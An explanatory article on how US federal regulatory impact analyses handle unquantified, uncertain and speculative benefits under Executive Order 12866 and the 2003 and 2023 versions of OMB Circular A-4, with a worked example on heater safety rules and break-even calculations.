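# Unquantified and speculative benefits in US regulatory impact analysis, and what the rules imply for claimed AI benefits

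## How a federal regulatory impact analysis works

A regulatory impact analysis (RIA) is the document in which a US federal agency estimates the benefits and costs of a rule it wants to issue and of the alternatives. The White House has required a formal cost-benefit analysis for most economically significant rules since the early 1980s, as Leiserson notes in *Reforming regulation* (2026). The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to write an RIA in its guidance, Circular A-4. Most of the work is routine counting of lives, hours and dollars. Effects that nobody can measure, and effects that may not exist, are harder to handle.

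Benefits and costs are harder to estimate when a rule concerns new technology. Suppose an agency required developers to test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities before release. The benefit would be a lower chance of catastrophe. The costs would include the testing itself and any delay to medical, scientific or economic gains. Economists have no long record from which to estimate the benefit or the costs, so the analysis would depend heavily on what the rules allow an agency to do without such estimates.

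### Who writes the analysis, and who reviews it

The agency that wants the rule writes the RIA, usually with its own economists. The duty comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed on September 30, 1993. Under section 3(f)(1) of the order, the test for a full analysis is whether the rule has an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or a material adverse effect on such things as a sector of the economy, jobs, the environment or public health.

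The dollar figure changed to $200 million during the Biden administration, and a 2025 Trump order undid the change, according to *The week in regulations* (2026), a running count of federal rules by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The duty also covers repeals, so an agency that withdraws a safeguard has to estimate what the country loses as well as what businesses save.

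Before publication, the agency sends the draft rule and its analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB. OIRA reviews them together, gathers comments from other parts of government and decides whether to clear the rule. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) explains that OIRA generally has up to 90 days, though a review can be shorter or longer, and that outside parties may request a meeting to give their views. The rule in that article, on how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evaluates chemicals, followed the usual course. EPA published a proposal in September 2025 and sent the final version to OIRA on November 4, 2026. OIRA also reviews proposals and many rules below the $100 million line. Its July list of pending drafts, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), includes a proposal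 on biotechnology products that does not count as economically significant and had been under review for six weeks.

Two recent changes affect how much scrutiny an analysis gets. Executive Order 12866 originally exempted independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), from OIRA's review of individual rules. A 2025 order ended that exemption, and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains how the agencies should comply. Mondaq's *SEC Submits Several Rulemakings For Review* (2026) reports that the SEC was sending OIRA three rulemakings at once by the end of August 2026. The second change reduces scrutiny. In October 2025 OMB set presumptive limits of 28 and 14 days for reviewing deregulatory actions, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*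 (2025). OIRA may therefore review the analysis behind a repeal much faster than the analysis behind a new requirement.

### What the order asks for

Section 1(a) of Executive Order 12866, reproduced in OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), directs agencies to choose the regulatory approach that maximizes net benefits, unless a statute requires something else. Benefits include environmental, health and safety advantages, as well as distributive effects and equity. The section also tells agencies to count effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider."

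Under Section 1(b) of Clinton's order, an agency may adopt a rule only on "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs." Ronald Reagan's 1981 order, which Clinton's replaced, had required that benefits "outweigh" costs, which suggests comparing two totals. "Justify" leaves room for a judgment that includes unquantified benefits, though the agency must still give reasons.

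### A small rule in round numbers

In a hypothetical example, an agency is considering whether to regulate a type of portable heater that sometimes gives off carbon monoxide. Twenty million Americans use this type of heater.

The analyst first explains why a rule is needed, including why buyers and sellers haven't dealt with the problem themselves. For a rule on heaters, the reason might be that shoppers cannot tell a safe burner from a dangerous one, and that the fumes also reach neighbours who never chose the heater.

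The analyst next sets the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. Last year's figures can be misleading here. Suppose the heaters killed 140 people last year, but manufacturers are already improving them, and deaths would fall to 100 a year without the rule. The analyst can credit the rule only with reducing deaths below 100. An analyst who started from 140 would credit the rule with 40 lives that the manufacturers would have saved anyway.

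Then the agency lists its alternatives, such as requiring a warning light, an automatic shut-off, or both a shut-off and a yearly inspection. For each one, the analyst estimates the effects against the baseline and, where possible, puts them in dollars. An effect is quantified once it has a number of any kind, such as deaths or tonnes of pollution, and monetized once that number is in dollars.

Monetizing an avoided death requires the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is a value for small reductions in risk, added up over many people, though the term often gives offence because it sounds like a price on a person. By the Circular's arithmetic, a rule that lowers the annual risk of death by one in a million for each of two million people saves two statistical lives a year (2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2), though nobody knows which two. If each person would pay $10 a year for that reduction,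 together they would pay $20 million for two statistical lives, so the VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same figure ($10 ÷ 1/1,000,000 = $10 million). The $10 million is a round number for the example; agencies publish their own VSLs.

With that VSL and twenty million users, the options for the heater come out as follows, with every figure for one year.

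| Option | Cost | Cut in each user's risk | Statistical lives saved | Monetized benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning light | $50 million | 1 in a million | 20 | $200 million | $150 million |
| Automatic shut-off | $300 million | 3 in a million | 60 | $600 million | $300 million |
| Shut-off and yearly inspection | $650 million | 4 in a million | 80 | $800 million | $150 million |

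The shut-off is the best option because it has the highest net benefits. Moving from the warning light to the shut-off costs another $250 million and brings another $400 million in benefits. Adding the inspection costs $350 million more and brings only $200 million. The warning light has the best ratio of benefits to costs, four to one against two to one for the shut-off, but that is the wrong test, and OMB warned analysts in 2023 not to use the ratio as a measure of net benefits.

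An agency that would rather not put a dollar value on life can divide cost by lives saved, a method called cost-effectiveness analysis. The light then costs $2.5 million per statistical life saved, the shut-off $5 million, and the shut-off with inspection about $8.1 million. These figures have the same weakness as the ratio, because the option with the lowest cost per life saves the fewest people, and the agency still has to decide how much saving an additional life is worth.

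Benefit-cost analysis treats a payment from one party to another, such as a tax or a pension, as a transfer, and does not count it as a benefit or a cost because one side's gain cancels the other's loss. Leiserson, of the Tax Law Center at New York University, argues that this makes the method useless for rules whose purpose is to move money, which were about half of the rules under OIRA review from 2002 to 2023. His example is a tax-avoidance strategy among large partnerships. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against the strategy that it expected to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of those measures, it identified only one economic effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the $100 billion covers the whole set of measures, but the example still supports his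 argument because the method does not count lost tax revenue as a cost.

### A benefit with no number

In the heater case, doctors also suspect that slow leaks, too weak to kill, damage users' memory over the years. No study has shown how much damage a given amount of gas causes. The shut-off would not catch these leaks, but the yearly inspection would.

Avoided memory loss is an unquantified benefit, meaning that the analysis can name it but cannot give it a number. The table still puts the shut-off $150 million ahead of inspection, but that lead no longer settles the choice. Inspection is the better rule if protecting memory is worth more than $150 million a year, or $7.50 per user, and the shut-off is better if it is worth less. Finding that tipping point is called break-even or threshold analysis. The monetized figures are still accurate, but they are no longer a complete account of the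 options, and the table doesn't show how much is missing.

Costs can also go unquantified. Suppose the shut-off requirement kept a new and much cheaper heater off the market for several years. An RIA would count the savings households missed in that time, a forgone benefit, as a cost of the rule. If nobody can estimate how good the new heater would have been, that cost is unquantified. If it exceeded $150 million a year, the warning light would have higher net benefits than the shut-off. If the new heater is only a rumour, the effect is speculative, which means that its existence, and not only its size, rests on weakly supported assumptions.

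In its 2023 guidance, OMB told agencies that when important effects have no dollar value, the alternative with the largest monetized net benefits will not necessarily do the most good, and that relying on that figure alone can mislead. OMB has since withdrawn the guidance, but the reasoning still holds, and Executive Order 12866 separately instructs agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify. An agency that identifies such an effect has to justify the weight it gives that effect.

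### The 2003 Circular, the 2023 Circular and the return to 2003

OMB issued Circular A-4 on September 17, 2003, and its text stayed in place for twenty years. In the covering memorandum to agency heads, Joshua Bolten, then OMB's director, described it as guidance on the analysis that Executive Order 12866 requires and as a refinement of a 1996 "best practices" document (Bolten 2003, *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*).

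In April 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14094, on modernizing regulatory review, and OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4. After public comment and peer review, OMB issued the final version on November 9 and announced it in the Federal Register (OMB 2023), together with a separate document answering the comments. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version took effect on March 1, 2024 for proposed rules and for certain rules that agencies issue without the usual proposal, and on January 1, 2025 for other final rules.

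Donald Trump then revoked Biden's order, a step that the labour-oriented Economic Policy Institute criticizes in *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. He dealt with the 2023 Circular in a separate order, Executive Order 14192, which he signed on January 31, 2025 and the Federal Register published on February 6 as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Section 6(b) required OMB's director to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The director did so in memorandum M-25-15, dated February 12, 2025 in the White House list of OMB memoranda. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, and Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, date the rescission to January 2025, when Trump ordered it, while *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) dates it to February, when OMB carried it out.

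So the 2023 Circular governed proposed rules for less than a year, and most final rules for six weeks. Very few finished analyses can have followed it throughout, which is a reason to treat it more as evidence of what OMB's economists thought was sound in 2023 than as a tested practice.

The 2003 text still appears to be in force. The White House list, which runs to June 24, 2026, has no later memorandum on Circular A-4, and no replacement or draft seems to have followed by late November. The requirement to do the analysis certainly survives, since people are still campaigning against parts of it. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports a call by Leiserson and his colleague Kathleen Bryant to exempt tax and transfer rules. Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, argued in February 2026, with some caveats, for updating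 the Circular again.

Executive Order 14192 also sets a budget for the costs of new regulations. For every new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and, so far as the law allows, offset the new costs by eliminating costs under those ten. For fiscal year 2025, the total incremental cost of new regulations had to be "significantly less than zero." For later years, OMB's director gives each agency a cost allowance. Benefits don't count in this budget. The heater shut-off would cost $300 million, so it would need $300 million in savings from elsewhere, even though its net benefits are also $300 million. The order exempts regulations on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions, and the director can exempt others. A rule that isn't exempt must both pass the test of Executive Order 12866 and fit the budget.

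### What force the Circular has

A circular is guidance, not a law enacted by Congress. Robinson describes the 2003 text as "best-practice guidance." Executive agencies must still follow it in practice, because OIRA reviews their analyses and can hold up their rules. But the circular gives nobody a right to sue. Executive Order 14192 states that the order itself creates no right that any party can enforce against the government, and Executive Order 12866 has a similar clause. Courts do review agencies' reasoning about costs and benefits, but under the statutes that govern each agency.

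Statutes also prevail over the Circular where the two conflict. The 2023 version explicitly stated that regulatory analysis does not replace the requirements of the laws under which agencies act, and Section 1(a) of Executive Order 12866 makes the same exception. Some of those laws bar agencies from weighing costs at all. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards under the Clean Air Act. EPA has still written RIAs for those standards to inform the public and satisfy the executive order, but it has had to set the standards on health grounds alone.

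## What Circular A-4 says about benefits that cannot be quantified

The 2003 Circular is in force again, so an agency that cannot quantify a benefit now follows its instructions. In its 2023 revision, OMB kept most of these instructions, but it reworded a few in ways that changed what an agency had to do and added some methods that the 2003 text lacks.

### The order of preference

OMB set the same order of preference in both versions. An agency should state an effect in dollars if it can. If it can't, it should give another number, such as illnesses avoided or acres of wetland saved. It should use a description only when it has no usable number. OMB preferred numbers because a reader can't judge the size of "a substantial improvement in water quality" or compare it with a cost of $80 million.

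Both texts illustrate the middle step with a rule that cleans up rivers in ways the agency can measure but cannot value in dollars. In 2003 OMB suggested reporting miles of cleaner stream for boaters and growth in game fish populations for anglers. In 2023 it suggested reporting visits to fishing areas and the number of fish that anglers land. The newer measures are closer to what people get out of the river, so they are easier to value in dollars later.

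Under both texts, an agency that does not put a dollar value on an effect should explain why, discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the information it does have, and describe when the effect would occur and how likely it is. If the effect could influence the choice of rule, the agency should also say where it would occur and who would be affected. The agency should include a summary table of all the unquantified effects and highlight or rank the most important ones. OMB suggested ranking them by how certain they are, how large they are likely to be and whether they are reversible.

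In the heater example, the table for the yearly inspection might list avoided memory loss and the annoyance of letting an inspector into the house. The memory loss is uncertain, possibly very large and probably permanent if it happens. The annoyance is certain, small and over within the hour. Most analysts would rank avoided memory loss first despite the uncertainty. But OMB did not weight the three criteria, so two careful analysts could rank a longer list differently and both be following the Circular.

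The same instructions apply to costs. In both texts, OMB gives the example of a permit system that may impose costs nobody can measure by keeping factories from trying new products or methods. OMB added in 2023 that some costs and savings do not appear in an agency's budget. If a rule shortens an application form, the staff who process it have more time for other work, which is a saving even if the agency spends as much as before.

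The main differences between the two texts are these.

| Subject | 2003 text (in force) | 2023 text (rescinded) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even analysis when unquantified effects are likely to be important | Agencies "should" carry one out | One "may be considered" |
| Meaning of the break-even point | Net benefits equal zero | Net benefits equal zero, or a different alternative becomes the best |
| Reasons for a missing number | The agency gives its own | The agency gives its own; OMB lists four common ones |
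| Disasters of unknown probability | No specific method | Break-even analysis of the change in probability |
| Very rough estimates | No specific method | Screening and order-of-magnitude analysis |
| Side effects that may not need formal analysis | "Highly speculative or minor" ones | Minor ones |

### Why the number is missing

In the 2003 circular, OMB gave privacy as an example of something too difficult to measure with the data and methods then available, but said little else about why some benefits cannot be quantified. In the 2023 version, OMB described four situations in which this happens and warned that there were others.

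OMB listed several effects whose social value individual choices do not reveal: human dignity, civil rights and liberties, equity, justice and indigenous cultures. Economists normally value an effect by willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to have it. For example, a survey could ask wheelchair users what they would pay for an entrance they can use without help. OMB accepted that such a figure was conceivable, but argued that it would often misrepresent the full value, because dignity may matter beyond its effect on anyone's welfare.

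Young children's safety affects their own welfare, but they cannot make the choices from which economists infer willingness to pay. Researchers can survey parents or study what they spend on child seats, but both methods measure the parents' valuation, which may be incomplete.

In other cases it is clear what to measure, but the data don't exist. Scientists may not yet know how much harm a pollutant does, and the experiment that would settle it may be unethical. The slow leaks from the heaters are one such case. Sometimes the agency could get the data, but only by spending an unreasonable amount of time or money.

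The remedy depends on which of these reasons applies. Research could eventually quantify the heater leaks, and a larger budget could pay for an expensive study, but neither would produce a complete monetary value for dignity. For gaps in data or resources, OMB advised agencies to outline the work that would fill them, so that researchers might take it up. It also told agencies to revisit old gaps, since an effect that could not be measured ten years ago may be measurable now. A reader can also judge whether expense is a good enough reason to leave out an effect, which it may be when the effect is minor but not when a billion-dollar rule depends on it.

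Kenkel, an economist who works on public finance and health, objected to the 2023 draft's treatment of non-monetized effects. He described standard benefit-cost analysis as a tool for testing whether a rule fixes a market failure and improves efficiency, and he listed this treatment among the draft's departures from it. The passage on dignity is the clearest such departure in the final text, since value beyond anyone's welfare does not belong in a calculation of welfare. Still, Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to consider equity and distributive effects, so an RIA has to cover more than that calculation. Kenkel's point is a good reason to keep dignity out of the net-benefit figure, but a weaker reason to leave it out of the RIA altogether.

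In 2023 OMB also separated effects that are hard to quantify from effects that are uncertain. An effect is uncertain if analysts know something about the odds but not whether it will happen or how large it will be. A flood wall's benefits are uncertain because nobody knows when the next flood will come, but an analyst can use a long record of floods to estimate the average damage avoided. A loss of civil liberties may be certain but unquantified. The slow heater leaks are both uncertain and unquantified.

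### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, calculates how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs, before net benefits fall to zero. OMB defined it in nearly the same words in 2003 and 2023. The figure of $7.50 per user in the heater example came from this kind of analysis.

The calculation is short. If B stands for the monetized benefits, C for the monetized costs and U for the value of the unquantified benefits, then

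net benefits = B + U − C

and the rule breaks even when U = C − B. A rule with costs of $90 million and monetized benefits of $60 million needs $30 million from its unquantified benefits. If three million people share them, that is $10 each. The agency has not shown that the benefit is worth $10 a person. It has told the reader what a supporter of the rule must believe, in terms that an ordinary person can consider.

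The 2003 text calls for a threshold analysis more firmly than the 2023 text does. In 2003 OMB wrote that an agency "should" carry one out if the unquantified effects are likely to be important. In 2023 it wrote that, under the same condition, one "may be considered for inclusion." The difference is slightly smaller than those phrases suggest, because another passage of the 2003 text tells agencies only that they should consider such an analysis. But an agency that now rests a rule on an important unquantified benefit without giving a break-even figure has departed from the guidance, or at least needs a reason, which it would not have needed under the 2023 text.

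OMB was more cautious about break-even analysis in 2023, which probably reflects the academic debate over how much can be concluded from a break-even figure. It told agencies that the method has strengths and limitations, and that they should not present uncertain net benefits as certain.

The 2023 definition is better in one respect, because it covers the point at which a different alternative becomes the best as well as the point at which net benefits reach zero. The 2003 definition covers only the second. In the heater example, the benefits of inspection would exceed its costs even if protecting memory were worth nothing, so the agency's real problem is choosing between inspection and the shut-off alone. In 2003 OMB did tell analysts to assess whether unquantified factors might change the ranking of alternatives, but it left that out of its definition of threshold analysis.

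### When two figures are missing

Many gaps involve more than one unknown. In a footnote to the 2023 text, OMB gave the example of a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year. The benefit of preventing deaths is worth $190 million a year, so the rule's costs exceed its benefits by $10 million before counting its effect on illness. Without the rule, pollution-related illness keeps 100,000 people home from work or school for an average of two days a year, a total of 200,000 days. The agency does not know what share of those days the rule would prevent or what preventing each one is worth.

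Let e be the share of days prevented and v the value of each day. The rule breaks even when

200,000 × e × v = $10,000,000

which simplifies to

e × v = $50.

If the rule prevents every lost day, each day needs to be worth only $50. If it prevents half of them, each must be worth $100, and if it prevents a tenth, $500. OMB set out the combinations in a table, marking each with a plus, a minus or a zero. The version below replaces the signs with annual net benefits in millions of dollars, calculated from the same figures. (The $67 is a rounded $66.67.)

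| Value of one day | 10% prevented | 25% prevented | 50% prevented | 75% prevented | 100% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0 | +15 | +40 | +65 | +90 |
| $200 | −6 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 |
| $100 | −8 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| $67 | −8.7 | −6.7 | −3.3 | 0 | +3.3 |
| $50 | −9 | −7.5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |

The zeros mark what OMB called the break-even curve, the set of combinations with zero net benefits. The rule is worth having only above and to the right of the curve. OMB described this boundary as a diagonal line, which it is in the table because of the values OMB chose for the rows and columns. On a graph with evenly spaced axes, v = $50 ÷ e is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. When effectiveness is low, a small improvement greatly reduces the value each day must have for the rule to break even, but it makes little difference when the rule is almost fully effective.

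The table's even split between ten positive and ten negative cells depends on which rows OMB chose, so it doesn't mean that positive and negative results are equally likely. Adding rows above $500 would have produced more positive cells, and adding rows below $50 would have produced more negative ones. To learn anything about the rule, the agency needs evidence about which cells are realistic.

An agency may be able to estimate the value of a lost workday, because in the 2023 text OMB allowed agencies to value working time at workers' full compensation, including taxes and benefits. If that comes to $200 a day, the rule has to prevent a quarter of the lost days to break even. The required share is probably lower, because people would also pay something to avoid feeling ill, so a sick day is probably worth more than the day's pay. This is one of OMB's reasons for preferring willingness to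 pay over lost earnings. The agency doesn't need an exact figure if experts agree that the rule would prevent at least 25 percent of lost days, even if they can't say whether it would prevent 40 percent or 70 percent.

OMB chose a favourable example, though, because the rule was only $10 million short and the agency knew how many days people were losing. Without the estimate of deaths prevented, the shortfall would be $200 million and e × v would have to reach $1,000, so even a rule that prevented every lost day would need each one to be worth $1,000. If the agency didn't know the number of lost days either, there would be three unknowns, and many more combinations would break even.

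### Disasters and rough estimates

The 2023 text also covers disasters. An agency may know roughly how much damage a disaster would do but have very little idea how much a rule would reduce its probability. OMB suggested that the agency calculate how large the reduction would have to be for the rule to break even. If the rule's costs exceed its other monetized benefits by G a year, and the disaster would do D of damage, the annual probability has to fall by G ÷ D.

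Suppose a rule on chemical storage has a shortfall of $300 million a year, and the explosion it is meant to prevent would do $60 billion of damage. To make up the shortfall, the rule would have to reduce the annual probability of an explosion by 0.005, or half a percentage point, for example from 2 percent to 1.5 percent.

But if the annual chance of an explosion was only 0.2 percent to begin with, no rule could cut it by half a percentage point. Removing the risk entirely would be worth $120 million a year on average, less than half the benefit the rule needs. An agency that knows D but has no estimate of the baseline risk cannot tell whether the required reduction is easy or impossible to achieve.

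Agencies can still do this calculation under the 2003 text. Its general definition of break-even analysis covers the case where the value of an unquantified benefit is a probability multiplied by a loss. The 2023 text explicitly advised agencies to do the calculation, and they lost that advice when OMB rescinded it.

They also lost OMB's advice on screening or order-of-magnitude analysis, which is for cases where the data are too poor for a precise estimate but good enough to indicate a rough size. In OMB's example, three factories release by-products through their air vents, and the agency cannot model where the air carries them but knows how many people live in the nearby towns. By assuming several plausible distances, it can work out whether the number of people exposed is likely to be in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands. That may be enough to decide whether the effect could change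 the choice of rule and deserves a proper study.

### Side effects and speculation

Many rules have effects that are not part of their purpose. In 2003 OMB called the good ones ancillary benefits and the bad ones countervailing risks. Its example of both was fuel economy standards for light trucks, which reduce pollution from refineries but may also make the trucks less safe.

Under the 2003 text, the analyst starts by considering, and perhaps listing, a rule's possible side effects. "Highly speculative or minor" effects may not be worth formal analysis. The analyst gives priority to effects that could change the ranking of the main alternatives, and must hold any side effects examined to the same standards of information and analysis as the rule's direct benefits and costs.

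For most side effects these instructions agree. They conflict when an effect would be large if real but there is very little evidence for it. The rumoured new heater, for example, is a priority because it could change the ranking of the options, but it is also speculative. OMB did not state which consideration takes precedence, and "may not be worth" leaves the decision to the analyst. The sensible course is to name the effect, explain the basis for believing in it, and put off any calculation until there is better evidence.

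The requirement of equal standards also means that if an agency leaves out a harmful side effect of its rule because the evidence is thin, it should not include a beneficial one on equally thin evidence.

The sentence on speculative effects applies only to side effects, not to a rule's main benefit, however weak the evidence for that benefit. A different passage in the 2003 circular covers main benefits. In it, OMB told agencies to give the key reasons an effect has not been quantified and contrasted two situations. In the first, analysts know how dangerous something is but not how many people are exposed to it. In the second, the existence of the danger rests on highly speculative assumptions, and its size may also be unknown. Agencies include both in the analysis as unquantified effects, but readers should be able to tell which is which.

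In 2023 OMB dropped both passages. It allowed agencies to skip formal analysis of minor side effects and no longer mentioned speculative ones. It added that an effect is not minor just because it is uncertain or hard to measure, and that low-probability, high-impact effects may be important to assess whether or not they can be quantified. It kept the rule of equal standards and noted that the evidence for a side effect is sometimes at least as good as the evidence for the intended effect.

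In 2023, OMB was still concerned about weak evidence, but it treated the problem case by case. For example, analysts sometimes value a benefit by borrowing a value from a study of something else, which is called benefit transfer. OMB told agencies to use professional judgment about whether a transfer was too speculative, and warned against using a study of visibility at the Grand Canyon to value clearer air in a city.

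Another instance appears in the explanation OMB (2023) published with the final text, which replied to some of the 4,498 public comments. The American Petroleum Institute and other groups had objected to analyses that assume foreign governments will respond to an American rule with similar rules of their own. They said this was often "extremely speculative" and did not belong in an RIA. OMB answered that agencies should examine the evidence in each context, and that predictions about foreign governments should meet the same standards as predictions about US states.

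Under the 2003 text, an agency can dismiss an inconvenient side effect as speculative without investigating it, even if the stakes are high. Under the 2023 text, that was harder to justify. But analysts can always think of another improbable disaster, and the 2023 text gave agencies less help in deciding when to stop looking for them.

### What the peer reviewers said

Nine economists and legal scholars reviewed the draft of the 2023 text for OMB, though some later accounts give the number as eight. Their reports are in Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues (2023), *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4*. OMB drew their attention to six topics, including unquantified impacts, and asked which practices would encourage agencies to take account of non-monetized effects.

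The draft's provisions on unquantified impacts caused much less argument than those on discount rates or on giving extra weight to the incomes of poorer people. In *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, Blomquist (2025) found that five reviewers commented on unquantified impacts in the nine peer review reports, mostly with approval.

Joseph Aldy of Harvard thought the guidance did a good job. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale supported letting agencies mention unquantified effects, but he mainly recommended that OMB press agencies very strongly to attempt a dollar figure, or at least a number. Joseph Cordes of George Washington University wanted agencies to identify and discuss every possible benefit and cost, tangible or not. Blomquist praised the sections on valuation methods. He thought that measuring things like dignity or civil rights would take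 care and sensitivity, and cited two scholars who had begun to include such values in benefit-cost analysis of policing.

Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania suggested that agencies put unquantified effects in the same summary tables as the dollar figures, or very close to them. Many readers look only at the summary table and would miss an effect described forty pages later. In the final text, OMB gave similar but less specific advice, telling agencies to put the discussion and the table of important unquantified effects in a prominent place.

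Blomquist supposed that the four who made no comment were satisfied and had chosen to spend their time on other topics. That may be true of some of them, but it is doubtful for one of the four, W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi lists topics including unquantified impacts and writes that, with very few exceptions, he had proposed different changes from the ones OMB made. He also writes that OMB changed little in response to the reviews. So there is good evidence that five reviewers broadly accepted this part of the draft, but not much evidence about the rest.

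According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB removed the draft's statement that relying on "a materially incomplete monetized BCA" (benefit-cost analysis) could be misleading. It kept a milder warning that such an analysis may not summarize the alternatives adequately. The edit made little difference because the final text has a similar warning nearby.

### How often agencies produce numbers

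Agencies often leave out the numbers that OMB prefers. *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, published in The Regulatory Review, cites a figure from a 2025 OMB report to Congress. OMB reviewed 30 major rules in fiscal year 2023, not counting rules that mainly transfer money, and eleven of them (36.7 percent) "did not quantify either costs or benefits." The phrase could mean that these eleven analyses quantified neither costs nor benefits, or that they left at least one of the two unquantified.

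Fiscal year 2023 ended on September 30, 2023, before OMB issued the final 2023 Circular. The agencies therefore wrote these analyses under the 2003 text, which has a firmer instruction on break-even analysis.

Agencies seem to quantify benefits less often than costs. The article cites a study of education rules in the *American Journal of Evaluation*, which found that 93 percent of the analyses reported costs and 82 percent reported benefits, but 71 percent gave a dollar value for costs and only 4 percent gave one for benefits. Education is likely to be an extreme case, because a school can look up what it pays to comply, while the benefit goes to children and may not appear until they are adults. An earlier study from a joint centre of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, covered rules more generally and found that agencies had quantified net benefits for 29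 percent of them.

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of the University of Chicago, quoted in The Regulatory Review, think the missing numbers could lead to both too much regulation and too little. An agency may reject a good rule because it ignores a benefit that has no number, or adopt a bad one because it relies on such a benefit with no way of knowing whether it exceeds the costs. The audits cannot show which error is more common, because they count the missing numbers but do not estimate them.

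Aldy wrote in his review that lower risk of death accounts for the great majority of monetized benefits across executive agencies. A rule that saves lives is therefore much more likely to look good in a cost-benefit analysis than a rule that protects privacy or improves schools, regardless of their actual merits.

A dollar figure is not always better evidence than a description. Aldy pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency still based its value for a life on 26 estimates, all from studies published before 1992. The income and risk data in those studies dated from 1978 on average. The agency had adjusted the result for inflation but had not replaced the studies.

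The Regulatory Review recommends more break-even analysis for benefits that are hard to measure. Its model is a 2015 Food and Drug Administration rule that required food facilities to adopt controls against contamination. Outbreaks of food poisoning are sporadic and hard to predict, so the agency calculated how much illness the rule would have to prevent to justify its costs. The Regulatory Review calls this a success because the method suited the problem, but does not report whether illness later fell by the required amount, which would be the better test of the rule.

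The record supports the title of Robinson's article on the Circular, *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Since 2003, the Circular has told agencies to quantify what they can, and to do a break-even analysis when they cannot quantify something important. Many still leave the numbers out, partly because the work is expensive. In her review of the 2023 draft, which Blomquist quotes, Christina Romer of the University of California, Berkeley worried that the new instructions would be difficult to carry out, and asked whether the research needed for a better baseline would itself pass a cost-benefit test. Aldy complained that the draft was nearly twice as long as the 2003 text, and thought a shorter document that told agencies clearly what to do would work better.

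Aldy also wanted guidance on checking results after a rule takes effect, which the draft did not contain. He proposed that agencies plan the evaluation while they are still writing the rule and publish the plan with it. For example, an agency that chose yearly heater inspections because of a suspected effect on memory could arrange in advance to test users' memory in homes with and without inspections. After several years, it might have an estimate of the effect that it lacked when it wrote the rule.

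## What Circular A-4 requires when effects are uncertain

An agency may have an estimate for an effect but not trust it. The heater shut-off might save 60 lives a year, or 20, or 120. OMB treats this differently from a missing number because the analyst knows something about the odds. The agency should report those odds as well as it can, and most of OMB's guidance on uncertainty covers how to do that and how much effort to spend on it.

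Research can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty that comes from chance. In the 2023 text, OMB illustrated both kinds with a car safety standard. Road deaths vary by chance from year to year even if the standard works exactly as planned, and nobody knows in advance how drivers will behave in the safer cars.

Not knowing which theory is right is particularly awkward. Suppose one group of doctors thinks memory damage from the heaters rises in proportion to the gas inhaled, and another thinks damage begins only above a certain dose. If the second group is right, the slow leaks may do no harm. An analyst who uses only the first theory can put a careful margin of error around the estimate and still miss that possibility. OMB suggested running more than one model where feasible.

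### How much analysis a rule needs

In both the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4, OMB listed three ways to analyse uncertainty and expected more rigour from agencies as the stakes rose. The least demanding is to discuss the main uncertainties in words. The second is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes an assumption and recalculates the result. The most demanding is a formal probability distribution of benefits and costs.

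Sensitivity analysis is most useful for finding switch points, the values at which net benefits change sign or a different option becomes the best. In the heater example, the shut-off saves 40 more lives than the warning light and costs $250 million more, so it is better only if a statistical life is worth more than $6.25 million. Inspection saves 20 more lives than the shut-off and costs $350 million more, so the shut-off is better only if a statistical life is worth less than $17.5 million. The example used $10 million, but if an agency's economists put the figure anywhere between $8 million and $13 million, they don't need to agree on it, because the shut-off is the best option throughout that range.

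Analysts usually change one assumption at a time, which can make a result look more robust than it is. If the value of a life falls to $8 million, the shut-off still has higher net benefits than the warning light, at $180 million against $110 million. If instead the shut-off saves 50 lives rather than 60, its net benefits are still higher, at $200 million against $150 million. If both happen, the warning light has the higher net benefits, at $110 million against $100 million. OMB noted in 2023 that analysts can also vary several assumptions together.

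In 2003, OMB required a formal analysis, meaning an estimate of the whole probability distribution, for rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more. In 2023 it kept that threshold but said agencies should do the analysis "when feasible and appropriate." For rules with effects below $1 billion but at least $100 million (2003) or $200 million (2023), OMB asked for more rigorous methods where the consequences are larger, especially where net benefits are close to zero. The 2003 wording and the $100 million figure now apply again.

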